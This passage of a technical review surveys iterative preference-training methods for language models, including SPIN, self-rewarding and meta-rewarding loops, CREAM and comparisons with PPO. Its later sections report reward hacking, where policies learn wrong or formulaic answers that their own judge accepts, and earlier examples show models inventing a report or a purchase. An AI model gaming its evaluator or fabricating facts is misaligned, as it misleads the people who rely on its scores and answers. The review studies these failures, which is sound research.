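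| Model | Leaderboard average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 5.94 |
| One more pass of supervised fine-tuning | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | – |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 6.46 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 6.65 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 6.78 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | – |
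| DPO on GPT-4-rated pairs | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | – |

The best evidence for SPIN is its comparison with further supervised fine-tuning. Training the model again on the same demonstrations lowered its average score by 0.9 points, whereas training it with SPIN to favor those demonstrations over its own answers raised the average by 2.7 points. GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, account for more than three-quarters of the total gain. The score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 60.9 to 60.0.

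The gains per round were 2.66, 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 points. Chen and colleagues read this as a sign that the model had reached a limit. But they also cut the learning rate to a fifth from the third round on and raised λ from 0.1 to 5.0 for the fourth, so smaller steps explain some of the decline.

The DPO model in the table started from the same checkpoint as SPIN and was trained on about 62,000 UltraFeedback pairs that GPT-4 had rated. SPIN nearly matched it after one round and passed it after two. But this was offline DPO on a fixed dataset, so the result doesn't show that SPIN can replace iterative DPO that uses a reward model. The leaderboard also measures knowledge and reasoning more than the qualities that preference labels usually reward. When the group ran DPO on the same UltraFeedback pairs after the fourth round of SPIN, the average of the six scores rose again, to 64.7 (the paper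 prints 64.05), so the labels evidently added something that SPIN had not supplied.

The group also tested whether training longer on the first round's pairs could replace a second round. Scores improved little after the second pass over those pairs and never reached the round 2 score. This suggests that fresh responses help, but round 2 also had twice as many pairs and a new reference model, which could also explain the difference.

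### "Human-annotated" answers from an OpenAI model

In this experiment, SPIN is a form of distillation, because the chosen side of every pair comes from a commercial chatbot. Chen and colleagues took the demonstrations from UltraChat200k, which they describe as a selection from about 1.4 million dialogues that its creators produced with "OpenAI's Turbo APIs". Yet they call the demonstrations human-annotated and present SPIN as a way to improve a model without a stronger one. Their claim that SPIN needed no new data holds, because the starting model had already trained on the same dialogues.

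In one of the paper's examples, the model learned to imitate a demonstration's opening but not its restraint. The prompt asks how the economic growth of Horsham, an English town, compares with that of its neighbours. In the demonstration, a chatbot says it has no access to the latest economic data and suggests official statistics. The starting model answered as if it had been given a text about the town. After one round of SPIN, it opened with nearly the same disclaimer as the demonstration. After three rounds, it still opened with a disclaimer but then quoted growth rates from a supposed 2019 PwC report.

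Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed demonstrations also limit how good the model can get. A model that matched p_data would answer only as well as the OpenAI model. In iterative DPO with a reward model, by contrast, the chosen response is the best of the policy's own samples, so it can be better than anything in the original data if the reward model ranks it correctly.

Some of a model's answers can surpass their demonstrations long before its whole distribution matches theirs. *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization* (Yang, Le and colleagues, 2025) ran SPIN on a Zephyr model and used GPT-4o-mini to score both answers in each pair. In each round, about 30% of the model's answers scored at least as high as the demonstrations, yet SPIN still rejected them. The paper treats these pairs as mislabelled, but its examples are less clear-cut. One prompt asks for a review of a recently bought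 piece of clothing; the demonstration says that the writer can't buy clothes, and the model describes a blouse it never bought. A judge that prefers the second answer rewards completeness at the expense of honesty. The 30% is better read as a measure of how often GPT-4o-mini's scores disagreed with SPIN's preference for the UltraChat demonstrations than as the share of pairs that were mislabelled.

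### Only the rejected side is on-policy

In SPIN, the policy generates only the rejected response in each pair, whereas in the loops of the previous section it usually generates both. The gain over further supervised fine-tuning suggests that fresh rejected responses alone can help, but the chosen responses may include answers that the policy would almost never give.

SPIN's published algorithm draws rejected answers only from the latest model, but Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, noticed that the official code draws them equally from the last two. They compared the two methods on Gemma-2B over three rounds, using a variant of SPIN with an extra penalty for moving away from the starting model. With answers from the latest model alone, the leaderboard average stayed flat, at 46.63, 46.57 and 46.69. With answers from the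 last two models, it rose from 46.65 to 47.19 and then 47.60. In this case, stability or variety seems to have mattered more than keeping every rejected answer on-policy.

SPIN also suffers from preference displacement, the usual weakness of the DPO loss. In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tracked log ratios during the first round of SPIN and found that demonstrations became less likely. The margin grew only because the model's own answers lost probability faster. This is a serious fault in a method meant to move the model towards its demonstrations. The exact solution in the second theorem should make an answer more likely when it is common in the demonstrations and rare in the model's output.

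### Instability in later rounds

Later groups that reran SPIN got smaller gains than the original paper reported, and their models' performance peaked early and then fell. The rows below use different sets of tests, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Work and model | Start | SPIN, best round | SPIN, last round | Modified method, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Zephyr-7B | 58.1 | 63.2 | 63.2 | – |
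| Yang and colleagues, Zephyr-7B | 58.7 | 59.6 | about 58.6 | 61.2 |
| SPACE, Mistral-7B | 48.4 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 52.4 |
| T-SPIN, Zephyr-7B | 38.6 | 41.1 | 40.6 | 43.5 |

The last row comes from *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which shares its lead author with *SPACE*. In all three reruns, the people who tuned SPIN were proposing a competing method. Yang and colleagues also list a single learning rate and a constant λ of 0.1, whereas the original schedule used smaller steps in later rounds. Some of the instability may therefore come from tuning.

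Both *SPACE* and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* attribute the problem to a vanishing training signal. If the model's answer is identical to the demonstration, the two log ratios cancel, the loss for that pair is constant, and any policy minimizes it. Both papers extend this argument from a single pair to the whole objective, where it fails because individual samples from two matching distributions still differ. The proof of the first SPIN theorem shows that when the distributions match, the expected loss is at least ℓ(0), and the current model attains that minimum. With the logistic loss, which is strictly convex, no other distribution attains it. A weaker version of the argument is plausible, because close to the target the useful gradients mostly cancel, and with one demonstration per prompt the remaining noise can move the model in a bad direction.

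Yang and colleagues observed stagnation more directly. After the first round, the log probabilities of the model's answers barely changed between rounds and stayed far from those of the demonstrations. This suggests that SPIN can stall well below its theoretical ceiling. They attribute the stall to the large gap in log probability, which they say leaves little loss to reduce. But each round begins with the policy equal to the reference model, so the SPIN loss starts at log 2 however large the gap is.

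The remedy has two parts. GPT-4o-mini relabels the pairs so that the better-scoring response becomes the chosen one, and a small trainable module adds noise to the reference model's predictions for rejected responses. Zephyr's average score rose to 61.2. Each part helped when added alone, but relabeling reintroduces the outside judge that SPIN was designed to avoid.

SPACE keeps the data as they are and scores each side separately. With equal numbers of demonstrations and model answers, its loss is

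$$L_{\mathrm{SPACE}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_t(y|x)}\right)+\log\sigma\!\left(-\log\frac{p_\theta(y'|x)}{p_t(y'|x)}\right)\right]$$

The earlier DPO example had log ratios of +5 and −3 in one case and −5 and −13 in the other, and the DPO loss was the same for both. The SPACE loss is 0.06 in the first case and 5.01 in the second, so it penalizes a model that makes demonstrations less likely. In training, the demonstrations did become more likely. Mistral-7B improved in each of five rounds, reaching a score of 52.4, and its GSM8K accuracy rose from 37.7% to 46.0%. Wang and colleagues also repeated the comparison of extra passes with a new round, using 50,000 new pairs per round and no old ones. The new round again did better, which removes one of the two confounds in the original test, though the reference model still changed. The SPACE loss has its exact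 minimum at p_data, as the SPIN loss does with λ = 1, so SPACE's advantage must come from how training behaves before it reaches that minimum.

T-SPIN, the method in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, adds a third answer from the starting model. The loss ranks the demonstration above the current model's answer and, with a tenth of the weight, the current answer above the original one. It also drops the reference model and compares plain log probabilities. After five rounds on 50,000 demonstrations, T-SPIN averaged 43.5 over ten tests, against 42.0 for supervised fine-tuning on all 200,000 and 41.8 for T-SPIN without the third answer. GSM8K and IFEval, a test of precise formatting instructions, account for almost nine-tenths of the gain. Part of the IFEval improvement may come from recovering an ability that the starting model had lost or that the test format had hidden, because the Zephyr starting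 model scored only 2.8% on it, while plain Mistral-7B scored 23.6% in *SPACE*.

Dropping the reference model also means that T-SPIN, unlike SPIN, does not stay at the target distribution once it reaches it. In the two-answer example, an exact first round of T-SPIN moves the model from (0.5, 0.5) to the target of (0.8, 0.2). In the second round, demonstrations and model answers have the same distribution, so the main term pushes the log probabilities of A and B towards equality. The small third-answer term only weakly opposes this, and the exact minimum is about (0.54, 0.46). T-SPIN's steady scores over five rounds therefore depend on stopping each round early, as SPIN's did at λ = 0.1.

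## Self-rewarding language models

In self-rewarding training, the policy itself picks the chosen response, whereas SPIN always uses an existing demonstration and iterative DPO relies on a separate reward model. The model writes several responses to a prompt, grades them against a written rubric, and then trains with DPO to prefer its highest-graded response to its lowest-graded one. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) at Meta and New York University introduced the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They argued that a frozen reward model limits what the policy can learn, whereas a judge inside the policy can improve along with it. The method also helps test whether the gains of iterative DPO come from distillation, because no stronger model labels the pairs. If the policy still improves, the labeller's outside knowledge cannot fully explain those gains.

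### The training loop

Yuan and colleagues started from the base version of Llama 2 70B. Their seed data came from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people wrote and ranked answers. They used 3,200 prompts with top-ranked answers to teach the model to respond, and 1,630 grading examples to teach it to judge. Open Assistant contains rankings but no written assessments, so they fine-tuned the model on the 3,200 answers alone, had it grade other Open Assistant answers, and kept the assessments whose scores matched the human order. Because 4 was the most common score, they also discarded some of the examples that received it.

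Fine-tuning the base model on both sets gives a model that they call M1. The next round runs as follows:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts after seeing eight examples.
2. M1 writes four responses to each prompt at temperature 0.7.
3. M1 grades each response out of 5, three times, and the average becomes its score.
4. The responses with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair. If the scores are equal, the pair is dropped.
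5. DPO with β = 0.1 trains M1 on the pairs, which produces M2.

M2 then writes and grades the responses that produce M3.

Under the marking scheme, a response earns one point for relevant information, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements usefully. The fourth point requires a well-organized answer "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective", and the fifth an expert answer without irrelevant material. The model writes a short justification before it gives the total. With this additive scheme, the model fine-tuned on answers alone agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs, compared with only 26.6% when the prompt described the five grades as alternatives to choose from.

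The loop still used other models. Llama 2-Chat, which wrote the prompts, had gone through Meta's own preference training on more than a million annotations. The team used Claude 2's comparisons of checkpoints to decide when to stop DPO. Neither model wrote or graded the training responses, so both had much less influence than a reward model trained on GPT-4's ratings has.

### Results for Llama 2 70B

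| Model | New pairs | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | Average answer length | Agreement with human rankings (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on answers only | – | – | – | 65.1 | 50.7 |
| M1 | – | 9.94 | 1,092 | 78.7 | 60.3 |
| M2 | 3,964 | 15.38 | 1,552 | 80.4 | 59.3 |
| M3 | 6,942 | 20.44 | 2,552 | 81.7 | 57.7 |

The AlpacaEval 2 win rate doubled over two rounds of DPO. On 256 other prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, M2 beat M1 in 55.5% of comparisons and lost in 11.7%, and M3 beat M2 in 47.7% and lost in 12.5%. The researchers also judged answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each, and found a growing advantage over the model fine-tuned on answers only.

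The answers also became more than twice as long, and these win rates are not corrected for length, so length may account for part of the improvement. In a later experiment, described below, some of the same researchers kept the length nearly constant and still found a large gain.

Performance on the mathematics and logical reasoning questions in AlpacaEval 2 did not improve. GSM8K accuracy fell by 2.6 points between M1 and M3, and ARC-Challenge accuracy fell from 57.5% to 53.1%. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the training mainly helps the model use its existing knowledge better. They also noted that Open Assistant prompts rarely require reasoning.

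The judge improved too, but mostly before the loop began. Of the 16.6 points gained in agreement with human rankings, 13.6 came from the grading examples in the seed data and 3.0 from the two rounds of DPO. The test set consists of answers written by people, so it does not measure how well the model ranks its own answers, which is what the loop depends on. Yuan and colleagues did not run a version that kept M1 as the judge, so their results don't show whether the better judge helped improve M3, which was also trained on more pairs and fresher responses than M2.

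The model improved when it was trained to prefer high-graded responses over low-graded ones, but not when the team only added high-graded responses to its supervised fine-tuning data. In that experiment, the team added 11,254 responses that the model had graded 5 out of 5, and the resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%.

### How a model can learn from its own verdicts

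A model's grades cannot contain knowledge that the model lacks, so the gain needs another explanation. One candidate is that judging is easier than writing. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, define a generation-verification gap that makes this idea measurable. A model draws N responses to a prompt and picks the one it considers best. The gap is the average quality of the picked responses minus the average quality of a single draw:

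$$\mathrm{Gap}_N=\mathbb{E}\big[Q(x,y_{\mathrm{picked}})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[Q(x,y)\big]$$

Here Q is a quality score from an outside judge. Motwani and colleagues had two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, write short stories and compare their own in pairs. GPT-5.2 preferred the stories the models picked from N draws to single draws more than half the time, even with N = 2. The advantage grew with N and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model. They credit Song and colleagues (2025) with using the same gap for self-improvement in domains with checkable answers.

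The judge can make many mistakes and still be useful. Suppose it compares pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and ranks the right answer higher 70% of the time. The DPO loss is then lowest when the margin for the right answer is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, so training makes right answers more likely. At 50% accuracy the best margin is zero, and below 50% training makes wrong answers more likely. This calculation assumes the mistakes are unrelated to anything the policy can learn. If a certain phrase reliably earns a high grade, DPO will make that phrase more common whether or not the answers improve.

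A second explanation, which Huang and colleagues (2025) call sharpening, needs no separate skill at judging. Training concentrates probability on the answers that the model already rates highly. In the simplest case, the reward is the model's own log probability, r_t(x, y) = log π_t(y|x). With the latest model as the reference, the exact solution of the RLHF objective becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y|x)\exp\!\left(\frac{\log\pi_t(y|x)}{\beta}\right)=\pi_t(y|x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

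Suppose β is 1 and a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One round squares these numbers and rescales them to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. After three rounds, the first answer has a probability of 0.98. In general, T rounds raise the original probabilities to the power (1 + 1/β)^T before rescaling, because the reward sharpens together with the policy. With a fixed outside reward, the corresponding factor is T/β, which grows only linearly with the number of rounds.

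Sharpening helps if the model's most likely answer is usually better than a random draw. If the right answer in the example is the one with a starting probability of 0.3, three rounds reduce that probability to 0.02. The process makes the model's most likely answer even more likely but provides no way to detect that it is wrong. This fits the results for Llama 2, which improved where it had to choose among answers it could already produce but did not improve in mathematics.

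### The guarantees of 2026

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse this log-probability version of the loop. They describe the starting model by a condition number, the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the model's most likely response:

$$\kappa_0=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y_0^*(x)|x)}\right]$$

A model that gives its favourite response half the time has κ₀ = 2. If the favourite response is 100 tokens long and each token has a probability of 0.9, κ₀ is about 38,000. Fu and colleagues say an update fails on a prompt if the new model gives its own top response a probability of at most one half. They prove that for some hard problems, any method that makes a single update from n samples fails on a share of prompts that is at least on the order of √(κ₀ log|Π|/n), where |Π| is the number of models that training can choose from. On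 these problems, a very uncertain model therefore needs a lot of data to become confident in one update.

For T rounds they prove an upper limit. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its top response a probability of at most 1 − δ is no more than the order of

$$\frac{A+B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}},\qquad A=c^{-1/2},\qquad B_T=\kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+(nc)^{1/2}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

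In this formula, c is the lowest probability that the model gives its top response on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log probability between the top response and the runner-up. The term B_T, which captures the starting model's influence, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues use this to explain why repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor start.

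The bound supports that conclusion less well than it seems. The definition of c includes the starting model, so κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c. B_T is therefore no larger than A after just one round, so further rounds can at most halve the bound. If the starting model is very uncertain, c is tiny and A stays large however many rounds are run.

The theorem's other assumptions also limit how well it applies to Yuan and colleagues' experiment. The set of possible models must contain the exact optimum, and β must be no larger than about 1/√n, which leaves almost no penalty for moving away from the reference model. The theorem's training loss fits exact differences in log probability, while Yuan and colleagues used only the order of written grades. Most importantly, the theorem concerns only confidence, so a model that gives a wrong answer with a probability of 0.99 satisfies it. Whether the answers get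 better depends on the generation-verification gap, which has to be measured for each model and task.

### Bunched scores and the meta-judge

A five-point scale makes it hard to distinguish between good answers. When Yuan and colleagues left the grading examples out of the seed data, the scores typically converged on 4, and the model sometimes failed to give a score in the required format. The two rounds then produced only 541 and 429 usable pairs, and the resulting models performed far worse than M2 and M3. The same problem recurs as a model improves, because more of its answers approach the maximum score.

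*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tried to improve the judge during the loop. The team started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and fine-tuned it on Yuan and colleagues' grading examples. In each round, the model wrote seven responses to each of 5,000 prompts and graded every response 11 times, so that averages could break ties. For each prompt, the team took the response whose grades varied most. The same model, acting as a meta-judge, compared the written assessments of that response in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. The assessments that did best and worst in these comparisons formed a second kind of preference pair. The team then used DPO to train the model on response pairs and assessment pairs together.

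The team also changed how they selected responses, to stop answers from getting longer. They chose the shortest response among those scoring close to the top and rejected the longest among those scoring close to the bottom. Average answer length then stayed near 2,000 characters.

The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 25.5% after fine-tuning on the grading examples to 39.4% after four rounds with a meta-judge. Self-rewarding with the same length control but no meta-judge reached 35.5%. This 10-point gain came with little change in length, so it is better evidence for self-rewarding than the original win rates. In the first round, training on labels from Starling-RM-34B, a much larger separate reward model, gave a win rate of 24.6%, compared with 27.9% using the model's own grades. Wu and colleagues suspect that the reward model's bias toward longer responses caused the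 lower score.

The benefit of the meta-judge itself is less certain. On Arena-Hard, the model with a meta-judge finished at 29.1% and the one without at 27.3%, with overlapping confidence intervals of about ±2 points. Wu and colleagues also had each model pick the best and worst of seven responses from the starting model, then compared its choices with GPT-4's. After four rounds, agreement was 64.5% with the meta-judge and 64.4% without it. On pairs that GPT-4 had selected, the meta-judge had a clearer advantage, 57.4% against 53.0%.

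Training on the meta-judge's choices also made the bunching worse. Where the grades differed, the meta-judge at first chose the assessment with the higher grade in 63% of cases, and after one round of training it did so in 98%. The training raised the judge's average grade from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 within two rounds. Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in those two rounds and used the last two to train only the model's responses.

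A judge may also favour its own style. Since both responses in a pair come from the same model, a general preference for that model's writing would raise both scores and largely cancel out. The harm comes from preferences for features that vary between its responses, such as length, a confident tone or a familiar structure. The marking scheme includes one such preference, because the fourth point depends on sounding like an AI assistant. When the reward is the model's own log probability, the score depends only on how familiar the response is to the model. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues measured how strongly style affected the grades.

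### Errors carried from one round to the next

Self-rewarding works less well with small models. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested it on the versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When these models graded answers in writing, average accuracy started falling in the first round of DPO. The paper's main experiments therefore replaced the written grade with DPO's implicit reward, log π_t(y|x) − log π₀(y|x), where π₀ is the initial model. A response gets a high reward if training so far has made it more likely, so if one round favours a bad response by mistake, the next round counts it as good.

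CREAM tries to limit the damage by asking how stable the rankings are. In each round, the current model and the previous one both rank five responses to every prompt. C is the share of response pairs that the two models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. The loss then gives some weight to the reverse of each label:

$$L_{\mathrm{CREAM}}=C\,L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_c,y_r)+(1-C)\,L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_r,y_c)$$

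With C = 1 this is ordinary DPO, whose loss keeps falling as the margin grows. With a smaller C, the loss is lowest at a margin of log(C/(1 − C)) and rises if the policy separates the two responses further. In CREAM's second round with Llama-3, C was about 0.73, which puts the best margin at 1.0.

The table gives average accuracy in percent on five tests of science, common sense and mathematics. Before the first round of DPO, Llama-2 scored 49.35 and Llama-3 scored 80.24.

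| Source of the labels | Llama-2, round 1 | Llama-2, round 2 | Llama-3, round 1 | Llama-3, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 48.00 | 40.08 | 80.99 | 80.71 |
| The model itself, with CREAM | 48.83 | 50.51 | 81.72 | 83.37 |
| A reward model and known answers | 58.86 | 59.35 | 83.09 | 82.12 |

Llama-2 lost more than nine points in two rounds of plain self-rewarding training. CREAM prevented this loss, but the model gained only 1.2 points, compared with 10 with outside labels. So when a model is a weak judge, regularization such as CREAM's mostly limits harm. Llama-3 gained 3.1 points with CREAM and finished slightly ahead of the version trained with outside labels.

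CREAM's published algorithm averages the agreement over the whole dataset and applies the same C to every pair, so it cannot single out doubtful labels, although Wang and colleagues present it as a way to learn less from pairs of similar quality. They also tested a constant, hand-tuned C, which reached 81.29 on Llama-3 and 49.95 on Llama-2. This version also avoided the collapse, so much of the protection comes from softening all the labels.

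Successive models can agree because they make the same mistakes, so their agreement is also an imperfect sign of accuracy. Under plain self-rewarding, M1 and M2 put only 39% of Llama-3's response pairs in the same order, fewer than two random rankings would on average. With CREAM, agreement rose to 73%, and to 92% a round later, but the models' accuracy at picking the better response stayed at or below 70%.

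### Grading one step at a time

Long solutions to mathematics problems are hard to grade as a whole. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed this with GPT-4o, whose scores for complete solutions agreed with human assessments at a rate of 0.32. When GPT-4o chose between two candidate steps instead, the rate was 0.88.

In one step-by-step self-rewarding method, the model writes six candidates for the next step of a solution and compares them in pairs. The candidates with the most and fewest wins become the chosen and rejected steps, and the solution continues from the chosen one. If all six have the same number of wins, the search goes back a step. DPO then trains the model on these pairs, with the problem and the earlier steps as the prompt. Each pair shows where a solution went wrong, unlike a pair of complete solutions.

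Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds of DPO on Qwen2.5-Math models and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks:

| Model and method | Before DPO | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, whole solutions | 51.9 | 53.1 |
| 7B, single steps | 51.3 | 55.7 |
| 72B, whole solutions | 57.1 | 55.8 |
| 72B, single steps | 55.9 | 60.6 |

The averages weight two small competition tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, as heavily as the large benchmarks. These two tests account for about four-fifths of the 72-billion-parameter model's gain, which came from solving three more problems on AIME and five more on AMC. On MATH, it gained only one point. The smaller model's 3.8-point gain on MATH is firmer evidence of improvement.

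Much of the judge's skill came from other models. Zhang and colleagues first trained a separate reward model on PRM800K, a dataset of labelled reasoning steps, and used it to find good and bad steps. OpenAI's o1 then wrote the judgments and explanations, and the team kept those that matched the reward model. After fine-tuning on about 4,200 of these examples, the 7B model judged 92.8% of test pairs correctly. Three rounds later it judged 92.2% correctly, although the policy had improved. The results therefore support step-wise labels, but not the idea that the judge and policy improve each other.

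### Late collapse when the policy games its judge

Yuan and colleagues stopped after two rounds of DPO, and Wu and colleagues after four. Longer runs with online reinforcement learning show that the policy can later learn to raise its score without giving better answers, as it can with a separate reward model. A model that judges its own answers provides no independent check on this.

Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, trained Qwen 2.5 7B with GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value. A frozen copy of the model judged the answers to supply the reward, while a program checked them exactly but played no part in training. With three of the four judging prompts tested, the policy eventually learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, so the judge's rewards diverged from the program's. With the most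 explicit prompt, this did not happen, and the policy improved by about 20%, as it did when the program supplied the reward instead.

On simple integration problems, the same kind of judge wrongly accepted or rejected about 10% of answers. The policy still improved, as the calculation with a 70% accurate judge would predict when the policy cannot exploit the judge's mistakes. However, the judge accepted a gradually larger share of wrong answers during training.

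Motwani and colleagues also found that reward and quality diverged in creative writing. With a fixed list of criteria, the training reward rose steadily, but story quality stopped improving after a few hundred steps. They then had a frozen copy of the starting model compare stories in pairs, and added a new criterion every 100 steps so that the policy could not keep exploiting the same weakness. With this method, the stories kept improving for more than 1,000 steps and beat the starting model's in 73.9% of comparisons, compared with 57.5% for the fixed list. Human readers preferred them in 70.5% of cases.

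Rentschler and Roberts (2026) report the clearest example of collapse in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K with a method related to GRPO. The reward was the log probability that the model itself, with its current weights, would answer "Yes" to the question "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward was based on the true answers. When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, repeating the final answer or declaring it the only logical conclusion, and the model still gave "Yes" a high probability.

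Adding other judges did not prevent this. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of the current model and three frozen models from other developers, and the policy found patterns that most of them accepted. Giving the judge the correct answers for some of the training prompts worked much better. Accuracy remained stable when the judge had answers for 10% of the prompts and declined only slightly with 1%. On those prompts, an empty claim of correctness no longer earned a high reward. A small share of answers may have been enough because the reward was a log probability, so a confident "no" could carry a heavy penalty.

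None of these experiments tested the same remedy in a self-rewarding DPO loop. A test would need few known answers, since 1% of a 20,000-prompt round is 200. However, self-rewarding has shown its largest gains in open-ended writing, which has no such answers.

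## How close these loops come to PPO and GRPO

Most experiments so far compare a loop with its own starting model or with DPO on a fixed dataset. Testing whether iterative DPO can replace online reinforcement learning requires training the same model with both methods, using the same prompts, the same reward and equally careful tuning. Few studies do all of this. In the first comparisons, published in 2024, PPO performed better, by a wide margin on programming problems. In a 2025 study by Meta and New York University, DPO performed about as well as GRPO, as long as the copy of the model that writes the responses was regularly replaced with the policy being trained.

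### Iterative DPO against PPO in 2024

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) compares offline DPO, iterative DPO and PPO on two dialogue tasks and two programming tasks. For dialogue, iterative DPO used a learned reward model and a reference model that was updated during training. For programming, each problem's test cases replaced the reward model. The table gives results for models based on Llama 2 7B (dialogue) and Code Llama 34B (programming).

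| Task and measure | After supervised fine-tuning | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, score from an outside reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, safe responses (%) | 52.1 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| SafeRLHF, helpfulness relative to a released model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems (%) | 38.6 | – | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| APPS, competition problems (%) | 3.9 | – | 3.7 | 9.1 |
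| CodeContests (%) | 15.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's set of 170,000 comparisons about helpful and harmless answers. On this dataset, iterative DPO closed 63% of the gap between offline DPO and PPO, as measured by a reward model not used in training. GPT-4 compared iterative DPO with PPO on 100 prompts, preferring PPO on 36 and iterative DPO on 28, with 36 ties. A difference of that size could easily be chance. Human raters also preferred PPO by a small margin, 38 to 33.

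SafeRLHF prioritizes safety over helpfulness. Iterative DPO raised the share of safe responses to 99.7% in two rounds, but its helpfulness barely changed over four rounds and stayed far below PPO's. A model can be safe by refusing to answer, and Xu, Fu and colleagues saw PPO do this when they removed every pair whose two responses had the same safety label, so the reward model could learn only about safety. They don't report whether the iterative DPO model also refused too often.

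The loop did much worse on programming. On APPS, where a problem counts as solved if any of five programs passes the tests, iterative DPO lowered the solve rate at every model size and difficulty level. PPO raised it substantially for the 34-billion-parameter model and less for the 13-billion one, but slightly lowered it for the 7-billion one. On CodeContests, a harder set, offline DPO produced meaningless code fragments and solved no problems.

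Both methods used the same problems and tests, but PPO received more tuning. With batches of 64, the first version of PPO solved 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, about half as many as iterative DPO. Normalizing the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and a slowly moving reference model to 44.4%. The team searched over batch sizes for DPO but otherwise used one setting. PPO also made 16 passes over the programming problems, whereas DPO made one because DPO's performance had deteriorated during training.

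The loop's programming data were also only partly on-policy. The starting model wrote five programs for each APPS problem, and if none passed, the team used the dataset's own solution as the chosen response. This must have happened often on difficult problems, since five attempts solved only 3.9% of the competition problems in the test set. Such pairs resemble those in SPIN. The loss also lacked the extra likelihood term that kept correct solutions from becoming less likely in Pang and colleagues' experiments. Plain iterative DPO failed on hard programming problems under these conditions, but a better-tuned loop might succeed.

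Xu, Fu and colleagues add a theoretical argument. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives each of the first two half the time and never gives the third, and the data contain a single pair that prefers the first response to the second. If the policy gives these two with probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

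The DPO loss is lowest whenever b is zero, even if the policy gives the unlabelled third response 90% of the time. PPO cannot produce such a policy, because the reference model never gives the third response and the KL penalty for giving it is therefore infinite. The paper concludes that every PPO solution also minimizes the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimize the DPO loss are not PPO solutions.

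The conclusion depends on that probability being zero. A real language model gives every response a nonzero probability, so any policy that minimizes the DPO loss is also the exact RLHF solution for its own implicit reward, which fits the labelled pairs equally well. The methods still differ in sampling. A PPO run that drifted towards the third response would generate it, and the reward model would score it. Offline DPO never generates it, while iterative DPO generates it in the next round and can then learn from the label.

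### How far offline DPO falls behind

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) matched the labelled data more strictly. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model on each of five preference datasets, once with DPO and once with PPO. The PPO runs used a reward model fitted to the same preference pairs, and prompts from the same dataset. The study did not test iterative DPO, so it measures the gap between DPO and PPO that a loop would have to close.

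PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, but only by 0.1 to 1.2 points (0.7 on average) in the mean score over 11 benchmarks. On UltraFeedback, the best dataset, DPO raised the mean score from 56.8 to 61.0 and PPO raised it to 62.2, so offline DPO achieved 78% of PPO's gain. The choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. DPO scored 4.3 points higher with UltraFeedback than with pairs from StackExchange.

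PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 1.3 points higher on reasoning, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. Its 2.3-point advantage in safety comes entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where DPO made the model much less safe than PPO did. On the other four datasets, the safety scores differed by less than a point. On AlpacaEval 2, PPO led by an average of 3.4 points.

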